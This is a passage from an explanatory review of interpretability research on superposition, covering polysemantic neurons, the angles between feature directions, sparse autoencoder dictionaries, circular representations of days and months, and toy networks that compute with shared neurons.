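inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs for the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. The same two trends appeared in all four families of ordinary models without experts. Whether larger models are "sparser" therefore depends on whether one counts the share or the number. An average over all tokens can also hide serious damage to a few rare abilities.

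In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, who helped discover the car and dog circuit in InceptionV1, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for most polysemantic neurons. Cammarata now thinks that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons that was supposed to represent the car. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's value) had one main job, and another 7% had two related ones. Many responses that looked unrelated seemed to have developed from one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one accepts as a single job.

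*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study of what neurons add to the residual stream, supports part of this view. It describes a Llama neuron that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs but not by its output, which is "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

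The "John" neuron is easy to describe, but it contributes the same word whether the text is about passwords or scripture, so a later layer can only distinguish the two topics by using other neurons. Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

A feature can therefore extend over many neurons without any of them being a random mixture. Much of the disagreement comes from treating these as one question:

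| | The feature relies on one neuron | The feature relies on many neurons |
|---|---|---|
| **Each neuron serves one feature** | A dedicated neuron, as the French neuron seems to be | Several neurons with the same job, as the "an" group may be |
| **Each neuron serves several features** | Two features that happen to share a neuron | The spread code of the toy models |

The search by Shilov and colleagues shows that the "an" behaviour relies on six neurons, but not what else those neurons do. Cammarata's audits of single neurons do not show how many neurons each feature needs.

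Other results suggest that individual neurons miss some of the information. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, single neurons account for the network's behaviour less fully than principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text, and these usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This could be because the information extends beyond the chosen neurons, but the classifiers also had the advantage of labels.

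Training can force a network to be simpler. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with few connections between neurons. Some of the resulting circuits could be drawn in full on a whiteboard. Such models are extremely expensive to train, and their simple circuits are no evidence that ordinary models have the same structure.

### Shared neurons with room to spare

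Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that polysemantic neurons can appear even in toy networks with more neurons than features. Finding such neurons therefore does not prove that a network has more features than neurons. In the toy networks, each feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons, and training that favours sparse activity concentrates the feature on one neuron. Sometimes two features end up on the same neuron by chance, which is called *incidental polysemanticity*.

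Features can share a neuron by chance even when most neurons are unused, just as two people in a small group can share a birthday. A set of 100 features contains 4,950 pairs. If each feature is assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about 5 pairs are expected to share one, even though at least 900 neurons remain unused. Even with 10,000 neurons, the chance that at least one pair shares a neuron is almost 40%.

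Incidental polysemanticity doesn't explain features that are spread over many neurons, because each feature it produces still has one neuron that tracks it closely. Most of the directions in Claude 3 Sonnet had no such neuron.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

The directions found in a network may not reflect anything it learned. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because their statistics did not correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to warn that sparse autoencoders, probes and several other methods can all produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random.

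A sparse autoencoder can find a direction that is active on "river" and little else even in a transformer with random weights, because each word has its own embedding and a random layer mixes these vectors without erasing the differences between them. That direction is easy for a person or a language model to interpret, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned. Random layers might also create some of the sparse structure themselves. Researchers have not settled whether this or the structure already in the text matters more.

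The barely trained autoencoders that Shi and colleagues cite raise a different problem, because the language model they were applied to had been trained. Even these autoencoders scored well, so high scores on the same tests are weak evidence that a dictionary has found the directions the network uses.

Both controls weaken the comparison between directions and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. The interpretability scores could be high for the wrong reason, and the low correlations with single neurons are ambiguous because an arbitrary direction in the residual stream would also tend not to match any single neuron.

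Some of the directions have much better support. One in Claude 3 Sonnet is active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It is also active on division by zero and other invalid operations. These errors have few words in common, so a random mixture of word embeddings is a poor explanation for the direction. When Templeton and colleagues raised the direction's value on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they lowered it on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault.

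The experiments on neurons avoid the problem of arbitrary dictionaries, since neurons are part of the model. In their controls, six random neurons had almost no effect where the six "an" neurons were decisive, and random groups explained less than a third as many prompts as the groups the search found. The strongest evidence here that trained language models spread some features over several neurons is the replaceable neurons of the "an" group and the many changes needed to corrupt a fact. The single copying neuron is equally strong evidence that they don't spread every feature.

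## The angles between feature directions

How much two features interfere depends on the angle between their directions. If the directions are perpendicular, the features can share hundreds of neurons without interfering. The toy models produced a few strong overlaps, such as those in opposite pairs and triangles, whereas the much larger network studied by Guo and colleagues had many weak ones. A large trained model could have either pattern.

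### The smallest possible overlap

If every direction has length 1, the inner product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. This number is their *overlap*. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. When F features share d dimensions and F is larger than d, some overlaps can't be zero. The average squared overlap over all pairs is at least

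(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

Shi and colleagues derive this from a table of the overlaps between all F directions. Each direction has an overlap of 1 with itself, so the diagonal of the table adds up to F. The table's eigenvalues measure how much the directions extend along perpendicular axes, and they also add up to F. At most d eigenvalues can be above zero, because the space has only d dimensions.

The squared entries of the table add up to the same total as its squared eigenvalues. This total is smallest when d eigenvalues each equal F/d, which gives d × (F/d)² = F²/d. Subtracting the squared diagonal entries leaves F²/d − F for the other F(F − 1) entries, and dividing by F(F − 1) gives the bound.

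| Features | Dimensions | Lowest possible average squared overlap | Average for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 1,536 | 768 | 0.00065 | 0.00130 |
| 50,000 | 768 | 0.00128 | 0.00130 |

The triangle and the pentagon reach the bound exactly. In a triangle, every overlap is −0.5, or 0.25 when squared. Random directions do worse in small layers, but they come very close to the bound when features far outnumber dimensions. The squared entries of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, so a random direction has an average squared overlap of 1/d with each axis. It has the same average with any other direction, since we can choose the axes so that one of them lies along that direction. The bound also approaches 1/d as the number of features grows.

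GPT-2's residual stream has 768 dimensions. If it held 50,000 features, the typical overlap between two feature directions would be 0.0358 in the best arrangement and 0.0361 in a random one, which are both angles of about 88 degrees. A small average overlap in a real model is therefore not evidence that training arranged the features carefully.

Among the 1.25 billion pairs of random directions in this example, the largest overlap would be about 0.22, far from 1 or −1. The nearly opposite directions that sparse autoencoders find in Gemma 2 2B therefore can't result by chance from packing many directions into one space.

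Small overlaps can also add up. If 50 features are present, each with a value of 1, and their false signals have random signs, the typical error in reading another feature is √(50/768), or about 0.26. This error depends on how many features are present at once, and barely on how many the layer can represent.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that a layer can reach the lower bound on average squared overlap even when some of its features are indistinguishable. Suppose a dog head and a car front both have the direction (1, 0), while a traffic light and a tree both have (0, 1). Two of the six pairs have an overlap of 1 and the other four have an overlap of 0. The average squared overlap is 1/3, which equals the bound for four features in two dimensions, but no read-out can distinguish the dog head from the car front.

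### Tokens in the output layer

Measuring the overlaps in a trained model requires knowing its features' directions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, avoided estimating them by treating each token as a feature. A language model's output layer contains one vector for every token in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, the model takes the inner product of its final activations with each vector, and a higher result makes that token more likely. Liu and colleagues examined this layer in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

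Every token's vector had a length above zero, so each model had many more directions than dimensions. This was almost inevitable, because a model with at most a few thousand dimensions has to score more than fifty thousand tokens, and a token with a zero vector would get the same score in every context. Tokens are also only a stand-in for features, since the output layer has a vector for the word "dog" but not for a property such as "written in French". A model would represent such properties in its inner layers, which Liu and colleagues did not measure.

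The average squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/width, so it was about half as large in a model twice as wide. Liu and colleagues called these data "quite noisy" and did not fit a line to them. The result suggests that typical overlaps are small, but random directions follow the same rule, so it isn't evidence of any particular arrangement.

They also used the rule to predict how a model's loss depends on its width. They trained the ReLU autoencoder on up to 10,240 features that occurred at different frequencies, and used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, to control how many features it stored. With enough weight decay, the network stored only the most common features, and its loss depended on how often the missing ones appeared.

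With negative weight decay, which pushes each direction towards length 1, the network stored every feature. Most of its loss then came from interference, so the loss also fell roughly in proportion to 1/width. The fitted exponents were 0.89, 1.0 and 1.01 for three very different distributions of feature frequency, where an exponent of 1 would mean exact proportionality. The loss fell faster than 1/width only when a few features were far more common than the rest.

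For the language models, Liu and colleagues fitted the formula

loss = C/mᵃ + constant

where m is the width. The constant stands for loss that doesn't depend on model size, such as the uncertainty in language itself. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width would therefore reduce the width-dependent part of the loss by about 47%, close to the predicted 50%.

The agreement is good, but it is only indirect evidence about angles. Wider models usually have more layers, which also reduce the loss. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the benefit of depth may follow a similar curve. The fit also uses a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and dataset. Shi and colleagues conclude that the results support a link between width and loss but do not establish its mechanism.

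Interference also seems to be uneven. In the toy networks of Liu and colleagues, common features had longer directions and smaller overlaps than rare ones. Guo and colleagues likewise found that more frequent features took up more space. Unequal frequencies reduced the loss, but the network had to be wider before every feature had a direction. If the same is true of language models, an average overlap understates the interference on rare features.

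### Directions in the inner layers

To study inner layers, Borobia and colleagues compared 40 published matrices with the bound. According to their abstract, 24 are sparse autoencoder dictionaries and 16 come from the language model LFM2.5-350M. Each column of those 16 matrices is the vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream. The introduction describes all 40 as autoencoders, but the detailed description of the sample supports the abstract.

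The measurement was of the interference that remains with the best linear read-out for each feature, not of the raw overlaps between feature directions. This read-out need not follow the feature's own direction, because tilting it slightly can reduce the false signals from other features.

The result depends on each feature's *leverage*, which is roughly its share of a dimension. If w is the feature's direction and the columns of W are all the directions, the leverage is

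h = wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹w

A feature's leverage, h, ranges from 0 to 1. If the directions span the whole space, the leverages of all the features add up to the number of dimensions. When each of the other features is set to 1 in turn, the squares of the false signals in this feature's reading add up to at least 1/h − 1. A feature with a dimension of its own has h = 1 and no interference. In the toy triangle, h = 2/3 and the total is 0.5, which is the sum of the squares of two overlaps of −0.5.

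Suppose a layer has four times as many features as dimensions, so the average leverage is 0.25. If every feature has that leverage, the interference on each is 3. If half the features have a leverage of 0.4 and half have 0.1, the interference is 1.5 for each feature in the first group and 9 for each in the second. The average is 5.25, or 1.75 times the minimum of 3. This ratio therefore measures how unevenly the features share the space.

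| Directions | Interference relative to the bound |
|---|---|
| Seven random sets with matching shapes | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| The 40 published matrices | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |
| Autoencoders trained on a language model with random weights, ten layers | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |

All 40 matrices had more interference than random directions in the same number of dimensions. The excess was at most about 20%, so the average interference was fairly close to the minimum. A ratio near 1 does not mean that the directions are nearly perpendicular, because the dog head and car front with identical directions had a ratio of exactly 1.

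The autoencoders in the last row help to explain the excess. EleutherAI, a research group, trained autoencoders the same way on SmolLM2-135M and on a copy of it with random weights. The ratio was lower for the random copy in all ten layers, so the uneven sharing reflects something the language model learned and is not just a result of training an autoencoder. This comparison is more informative than interpretability scores, which can be high even for random networks, but it involves only one small model.

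The ratio also depended on the layer. For Qwen3-8B, it was 1.2018 at layer 17 but 1.0178 at the last layer. Dictionary size had much less effect. In one layer of Pythia-160M, the ratio stayed between 1.067 and 1.075 as the number of directions rose from about 5 to 85 times the number of dimensions.

Borobia and colleagues also calculated how many features can be present before some feature becomes impossible to detect reliably with any linear rule and threshold. Failure was guaranteed once 13 to 45 features were present, depending on the matrix. For random directions, that number was 4 to 40 features higher. These are worst cases, and the combinations of features behind them may never occur in practice. Both measures also count dictionary directions that are never active.

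### When overlap helps

One possible reason for the uneven sharing is that related features lie close together. Prieto and colleagues studied this using text from Wikipedia, because words in real text are correlated. They trained the ReLU autoencoder on records of which words appeared in each block of text, using the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common ones such as prepositions.

With 200 hidden numbers, the network placed words with related meanings close together, in clusters such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 hidden numbers, but adding weight decay restored them.

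Weight decay favours clusters because they need shorter directions. If a network keeps the words apart and uses the ReLU to remove interference, each stored word needs a direction with a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about the number of words. If the network instead reconstructs words from patterns that they share, the squared lengths can add up to only the number of hidden numbers. With 10,000 words and 200 hidden numbers, the total is about 10,000 in the first case and can be 200 in the second.

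As with "Christmas", interference helped the network reconstruct "Beatles". The network reconstructed the word with an R² above 0.5 on new text, but did very poorly when the word appeared alone. In 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reconstruction. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias helped prevent a false positive.

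This way of storing a word works only when some of the usual related words appear with it, so it would fail on a passage that contained "Beatles" but none of those words.

Some words relied less on their neighbours. In a network with 800 hidden numbers, a linear read-out recovered the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5. Another 4,073 words reached this level only with a nonlinear read-out, as in the original toy models.

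The months formed a circle in calendar order, like the twelve artificial features in the earlier experiment. The same circle appeared when Prieto and colleagues analysed the word lists without a network, so it came from the data. "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they usually appear with. If all twelve months appeared together, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancelled out.

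As Prieto and colleagues widened the network's hidden layer, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular to each other, while those for the Roman numerals I to X kept an ordered pattern up to larger widths. The same network can therefore arrange different groups of features differently.

Clusters of related features and circles of months also appear in language models. These experiments show that correlations in text are enough to produce such shapes, but the shapes in language models may have another cause, because a language model has to predict text and not just compress it.

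A task can produce a shape even when its inputs are uncorrelated. In another experiment, Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to work out the direction from one US city to another, such as north-west. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the network couldn't learn which cities tend to appear together. It still arranged the cities as they are on a map, and a linear read-out predicted the coordinates of cities it wasn't trained on with an R² of 0.98.

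The network also used these coordinates. When the researchers kept only the two directions that carried them, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2%. When they removed those two directions and kept the rest, it fell to 22.4%. In this case the map represents two numbers that the task requires, not a thousand city features compressed into a plane.

### Circles and curves

A position on a map or a circle needs two numbers, so Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) allow a feature's value to be a vector instead of a single number in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. A feature counts as truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation or shift of the axes can split it into simpler features that vary independently or are never present together.

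"Breed of dog" fails this test if each breed has its own perpendicular direction, because a network could treat each breed as a separate feature. Points spread around a circle pass it because their horizontal and vertical coordinates are usually both nonzero and are not independent, since knowing one narrows the other to two values.

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that span more than one dimension, such as circles. An autoencoder tends to represent a circle with many directions placed around it, so that a few of them are enough for any one point. Two perpendicular directions could also describe the circle, but most points would then require both, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The researchers grouped the autoencoder directions that overlapped strongly, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked for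 shapes.

Researchers found that GPT-2 represents the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century as circles, each in order. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. Large overlaps between directions in a dictionary can therefore mean that those directions describe parts of one feature. This may also explain some of the uneven leverage in the published dictionaries.

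Engels and colleagues altered the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and concluded that the models use them for calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday. But Feucht, Haklay and colleagues later found, in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. So a model can arrange a concept in a circle without using that circle for every calculation.

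The activations for the days of the week can form a circle without the points between the days representing anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved the activation for a day's name along it in equal steps. At layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between, so the model behaved as if there were seven separate states. The change was smoother at layer 28, close to the output.

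They also checked whether the gaps between days could represent the time of day. In sentences such as "It was 6 pm on Monday", later times moved the activation towards the next day, as Engels and colleagues had reported. But the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size.

Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size outside the plane of the circle of days moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign of the push. The main direction for clock time was at 88 degrees to this plane. Time of day therefore seems to have its own direction, almost perpendicular to the plane of the days.

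When a sentence was uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the days, rather than in the gap between them. When the sentence favoured neither day, the activation moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre.

In ordinary web text, the model's representations of the days of the week at first seemed widely scattered. Much of this scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues put each day at the end of the same passage and subtracted the average of the seven representations, which left seven distinct groups.

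These results weaken the case for a continuous circle, but days are discrete, and the layout may differ for a property such as colour. Part of the step-like pattern also came from the model's predictions of day names. Even so, the seven days are the closest match in these studies to the polygons of the toy models. If they were evenly spaced, neighbouring days would have an overlap of 0.62 within their plane, compared with about 0.04 for random directions in GPT-2. The days also follow calendar order, whereas the order of the features in the toy pentagon does not matter, because they are independent and equally important.

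Other quantities vary along curves. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied a counting task in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), which Shi and colleagues cite as evidence for curved representations in language models. A curve can make a particular value easier to detect. A linear read-out can peak at a chosen count if the activations follow a curve, whereas along a straight line it can only rise or fall steadily as the count increases.

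### What this means for dog heads and car fronts

In the toy models, features are assumed to be independent and to have one direction each. Independence is false for words in text. A single direction is false for features such as a position on a map, and doubtful for months and other cyclic concepts. These exceptions explain only why particular groups of features lie close together or form circles, and they are compatible with small overlaps between most unrelated features.

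Language models clearly have more directions than dimensions in their output layers. The evidence is weaker for inner layers, because researchers count directions there with an autoencoder and choose the size of its dictionary. The count also depends on whether a circle covered by twenty dictionary directions is one feature or twenty.

Two networks can learn the same features but store them at different angles to one another. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) calculated that if two networks gave the same 10,000 features independent random directions in 1,000 dimensions, their activations would score only about 9% similarity on two standard measures. In pretrained vision and language models, sparse autoencoder features matched better across models than raw activations did. This is consistent with different models storing similar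 features at different angles.

The angle between the directions for dog heads and car fronts may therefore vary from one network to another, and none of these studies measured it. For two unrelated features in a wide layer, the most likely angle is close to 90 degrees. A photograph of a dog in front of a car would then activate both directions with little interference.

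## Computing with shared neurons

A layer can store dog heads and car fronts in nearly perpendicular directions without having a separate feature for "a dog head and a car front together". No linear read-out can produce that feature. Let f₁ and f₂ be the readings for the two stored features, each 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Their sum, for example, is 1 when only one is present, but the new feature should be 0 unless both are. A neuron can produce it by computing ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), which is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise.

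A layer can store a feature as a direction in its activations, but it needs a nonlinearity to compute a new feature that isn't a linear combination of existing ones. The layer has only one nonlinearity per neuron. In *computation in superposition*, a layer computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons by using each neuron for several of them.

Computing with features takes more neurons than storing them does. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied families of tasks such as detecting when both members of chosen pairs of features are present. They proved that if a network design can handle every task with m outputs in such a family, its number of neurons must grow at least as fast as √(m log m). For storage, the number can grow as slowly as log m. If m rises from a thousand to a million, log m doubles, while √(m log m) grows about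 45-fold.

### Absolute values from a shared neuron

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute value of each input. The inputs range from −1 to 1 and are usually zero. Each network computes h = ReLU(W₁x) and then y = ReLU(W₂h + b).

Because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two neurons can compute the absolute value of one input, one for its positive side and one for its negative side. A network with three inputs and six neurons learned to do this. Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 100 inputs but only 40 neurons, enough to give 20 inputs a pair each. Each neuron responded to a single input when inputs were often active, but neurons responded to several when inputs were active rarely enough.

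In one trained network, some of the sharing used two neurons with different roles. In round numbers, the shared neuron receives input A with a weight of 2 and input B with a weight of −½, so positive values of A and negative values of B both activate it. It then adds half its value to A's output and twice its value to B's output.

Suppose A is 0.8 and B is 0. The shared neuron's value is 1.6, which correctly adds 0.8 to A's output but also adds 3.2 to B's output, which should be 0. A second neuron suppresses this false output. If it equals A whenever A is positive, and subtracts five times that value from B's output, B's total is 3.2 − 4 = −0.8, which the final ReLU turns into 0.

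| A | B | Shared neuron | Second neuron | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |

In the second row, B causes a false output of 0.2 for A, which is small enough to tolerate. In the third row, both inputs are active and the network loses B. Other neurons handle negative values of A and positive values of B. The arrangement saves a neuron only if the second neuron is also used for something else, since two dedicated neurons could handle positive values of A and negative values of B without error.

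This is the closest toy case to a real ReLU neuron that holds several features. The shared neuron is ambiguous on its own, because its value is 0.4 both when A is 0.2 and when B is −0.8. Only A can raise it above 0.5, so its strongest activations all come from A, while weaker ones can come from either input. Elhage and colleagues point out that many neurons in language models also have one clear meaning at high values and a mixture at lower ones.

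The pattern is a small spread code, because the network separates the two inputs by using the second neuron, which is active for A but not for B. It also looks a little like an offset code, but A's range includes all of B's.

Elhage and colleagues could not use the loss to measure how much sharing neurons helped, because making the inputs rarer also changes the task. A better test needs a task for which researchers know the best possible loss without sharing.

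### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built a network that seemed to compute with shared neurons. It has 100 inputs, each usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1, and has to output x + ReLU(x) for each input x. A residual connection carries x past the hidden layer, so the hidden layer only has to add the 100 ReLUs, but it has only 50 neurons.

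Without sharing, the network could compute 50 ReLUs exactly and ignore the other 50. When an ignored input is active, its squared error averages 1/6, because half of the values are negative and need no output, and x² averages 1/3 over the positive half. The average over all 100 functions is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network's loss was lower, about 0.06, and each of its neurons contributed to many functions.

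Braun and colleagues had built the network to test a method for splitting weights into separate mechanisms, and the method found one mechanism for each of the 100 functions. But they suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" and left open whether it was computation in superposition.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The network gives each input a fixed random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions, where two directions typically overlap by about 0.03. The residual connection therefore returns each input plus small amounts of the other 99, and the neurons have to correct for these as well as compute the ReLUs. Training them is equivalent to training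 a plain layer of 50 neurons on the target

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed. If inputs 1 and 2 overlap by 0.03, for instance, an input 2 of 1 changes the target for output 1 by −0.03.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network's loss on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.083. When they replaced M with random numbers, the loss fell as the standard deviation of those numbers increased to about 0.03, and then rose again. Braun and colleagues' result might still have been genuine if mixing only helped the network learn a good way to share neurons. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing. The loss immediately returned to 0.083.

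The mixing term makes the task easier, probably because it enlarges the target along some directions in the space of inputs and shrinks it along others. Fifty neurons can then fit the larger part, and leaving out the smaller part adds little error. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons' weights did lie mostly in the 50 directions that M enlarges. They could not fully explain the network, though. Weights they derived from M alone also beat 0.083, but by less than the trained weights did. The 0.083 figure is exact only without mixing, so it is not a strict baseline for the original network.

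### How the loss decides

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x). Each of the 100 inputs was active 2% of the time. The network again learned half the functions and ignored the rest when trained with squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error.

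The choice of loss can determine whether sharing neurons is better than ignoring a feature. Suppose ignoring an active feature causes one error of 0.6, while sharing neurons causes 40 errors of 0.1, mostly false outputs for absent features. The squared errors add up to 0.36 without sharing and 0.40 with it, so sharing is slightly worse. The fourth powers add up to 0.13 without sharing and 0.004 with it, so sharing reduces the loss by a factor of about 32.

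Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried powers of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8, and all of them gave an even solution. They measured evenness by dividing the standard deviation of the 100 features' errors by their mean. This ratio was at most 0.046 for powers above 2, compared with 0.999 for squared error. It would be 1 if the network computed half the features perfectly and ignored the other half.

In the fourth-power network, each feature activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The input weights form two separate groups, about 0.34 to the neurons in a feature's set and about −0.02 to the others. The output layer reads each feature from essentially the same neurons that encode it.

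To test whether the choice of neurons identifies a feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the values that one feature produced on its neurons and placed them on another feature's neurons, for every pair of features with the same number of neurons. The strongest output always belonged to the feature whose neurons received the values. In this network, the feature with the strongest output therefore depends on which neurons are active, not on their exact values, as in a spread code and unlike in an offset code.

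The table compares the trained network's fourth-power loss with that of several alternatives.

| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1 |
| Same sets of neurons, all weights set by three fitted numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed sets of five neurons, with equal use of neurons and small overlaps | 1.12 |
| Random sets of five neurons | 1.90 |
| Half the functions exact, a constant output for the rest | about 26 |
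| Half the functions exact, the rest ignored | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

The designed sets do almost as well as the learned ones, so the choice of neurons hardly matters as long as the sets overlap little. The network also reduces interference by outputting only about 81% of the correct value when a feature is active, which makes the false outputs for absent features smaller too.

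The comparison with the naive solutions is strong evidence that this network computes with shared neurons, since no mixing term can explain its advantage. But the network was trained on fourth-power error, the loss that favours sharing. Language models are mainly trained to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct next token, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. It is an open question whether this loss also pushes neurons towards sharing.

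### Detecting pairs with random sets of neurons

The learned solution resembles an earlier theoretical design from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024). The design detects every pair of features that are present together. With one neuron per pair, 100 features would need 4,950 neurons. The design instead connects each neuron to a small random set of features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so a neuron is active only if at least two features in its set are present.

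A read-out detects a dog head together with a car front by averaging all the neurons whose sets contain both features. Suppose there are five such neurons, and one of them also has "tree" in its set.

| Photograph contains | Values of the five neurons | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Dog head and car front | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Dog head only | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Dog head and tree | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 |
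| Dog head, car front and tree | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.2 |

The tree causes an error of 0.2. Such errors become small when the average includes more neurons and few features are present at once. Hänni and colleagues proved that a network can detect all pairs of features with a number of neurons that grows more slowly than the number of features, even though the number of pairs grows with the square of that number. This is consistent with Adler and Shavit's bound, because detecting all pairs is one fixed task and the bound concerns designs that can handle any task from a family. The proof applies only when the number of features is very large, so it gives no guarantee for a network with 100 features.

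Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the match with the trained network is loose, because their network computes ReLUs of continuous inputs rather than functions of pairs of on-off features. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the pair task itself, and the networks learned a different solution. In the standard setting, each network had 100 input features and 1,000 neurons, and exactly three features were present at a time. Every neuron read every feature, with a weight of either about 0.1 or about −0.25.

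For any two features, these weights divide the neurons into four groups. The table gives each group's value with a bias of 0.05, ignoring all other features.

| Present | Both weights positive | Positive for dog, negative for car | Negative for dog, positive for car | Both weights negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Dog head | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Car front | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
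| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by four gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, as the task requires. The real network averages over many neurons in each group to reduce interference from other features. Every neuron therefore helps detect every pair, and this arrangement persisted even when the networks had enough neurons for each pair to have its own.

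Newgas used a form of squared error, so squared error does not always make a network drop half its functions. However, the loss gave extra weight to the rare cases in which at least one feature of a pair was present. Together, the two experiments suggest that networks can learn to share neurons, but that how they share them depends on the task and the loss.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a linear read-out can detect all the pairs from a wide enough layer with random weights. So even if a researcher can read "dog head and car front" from a layer, the network may never have learned to compute it.

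### Error correction in language models

Computing with shared neurons creates interference, and in a deep network the errors can build up from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore added error-correcting layers to their designs. Such a layer has to preserve signals along feature directions while suppressing disturbances in other directions. Finding this behavior in a language model would be indirect evidence that the model computes in superposition.

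In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) looked for such error correction in six language models, mainly Gemma 2 9B. They turned the residual-stream vector at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, without changing its length, and measured how much the vector at the second-to-last layer changed. Small turns had little effect. They recorded the angle at which the change passed a threshold, using the median over 30 short pieces of web text.

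They then did the same for mixtures of two directions. If the model is particularly sensitive to each direction, a mixture should need a larger turn than either direction alone. To describe this, they scaled each direction so that it reaches the threshold at a size of 1. A mixture with components u and v then reaches the threshold when

uᵖ + vᵖ = 1

With p = 2, only the total size matters, and an equal mixture also reaches the threshold at size 1. With p = 3, the mixture has to be 12% larger. If each direction had an independent threshold, p would be infinite and the mixture would have to be 41% larger.

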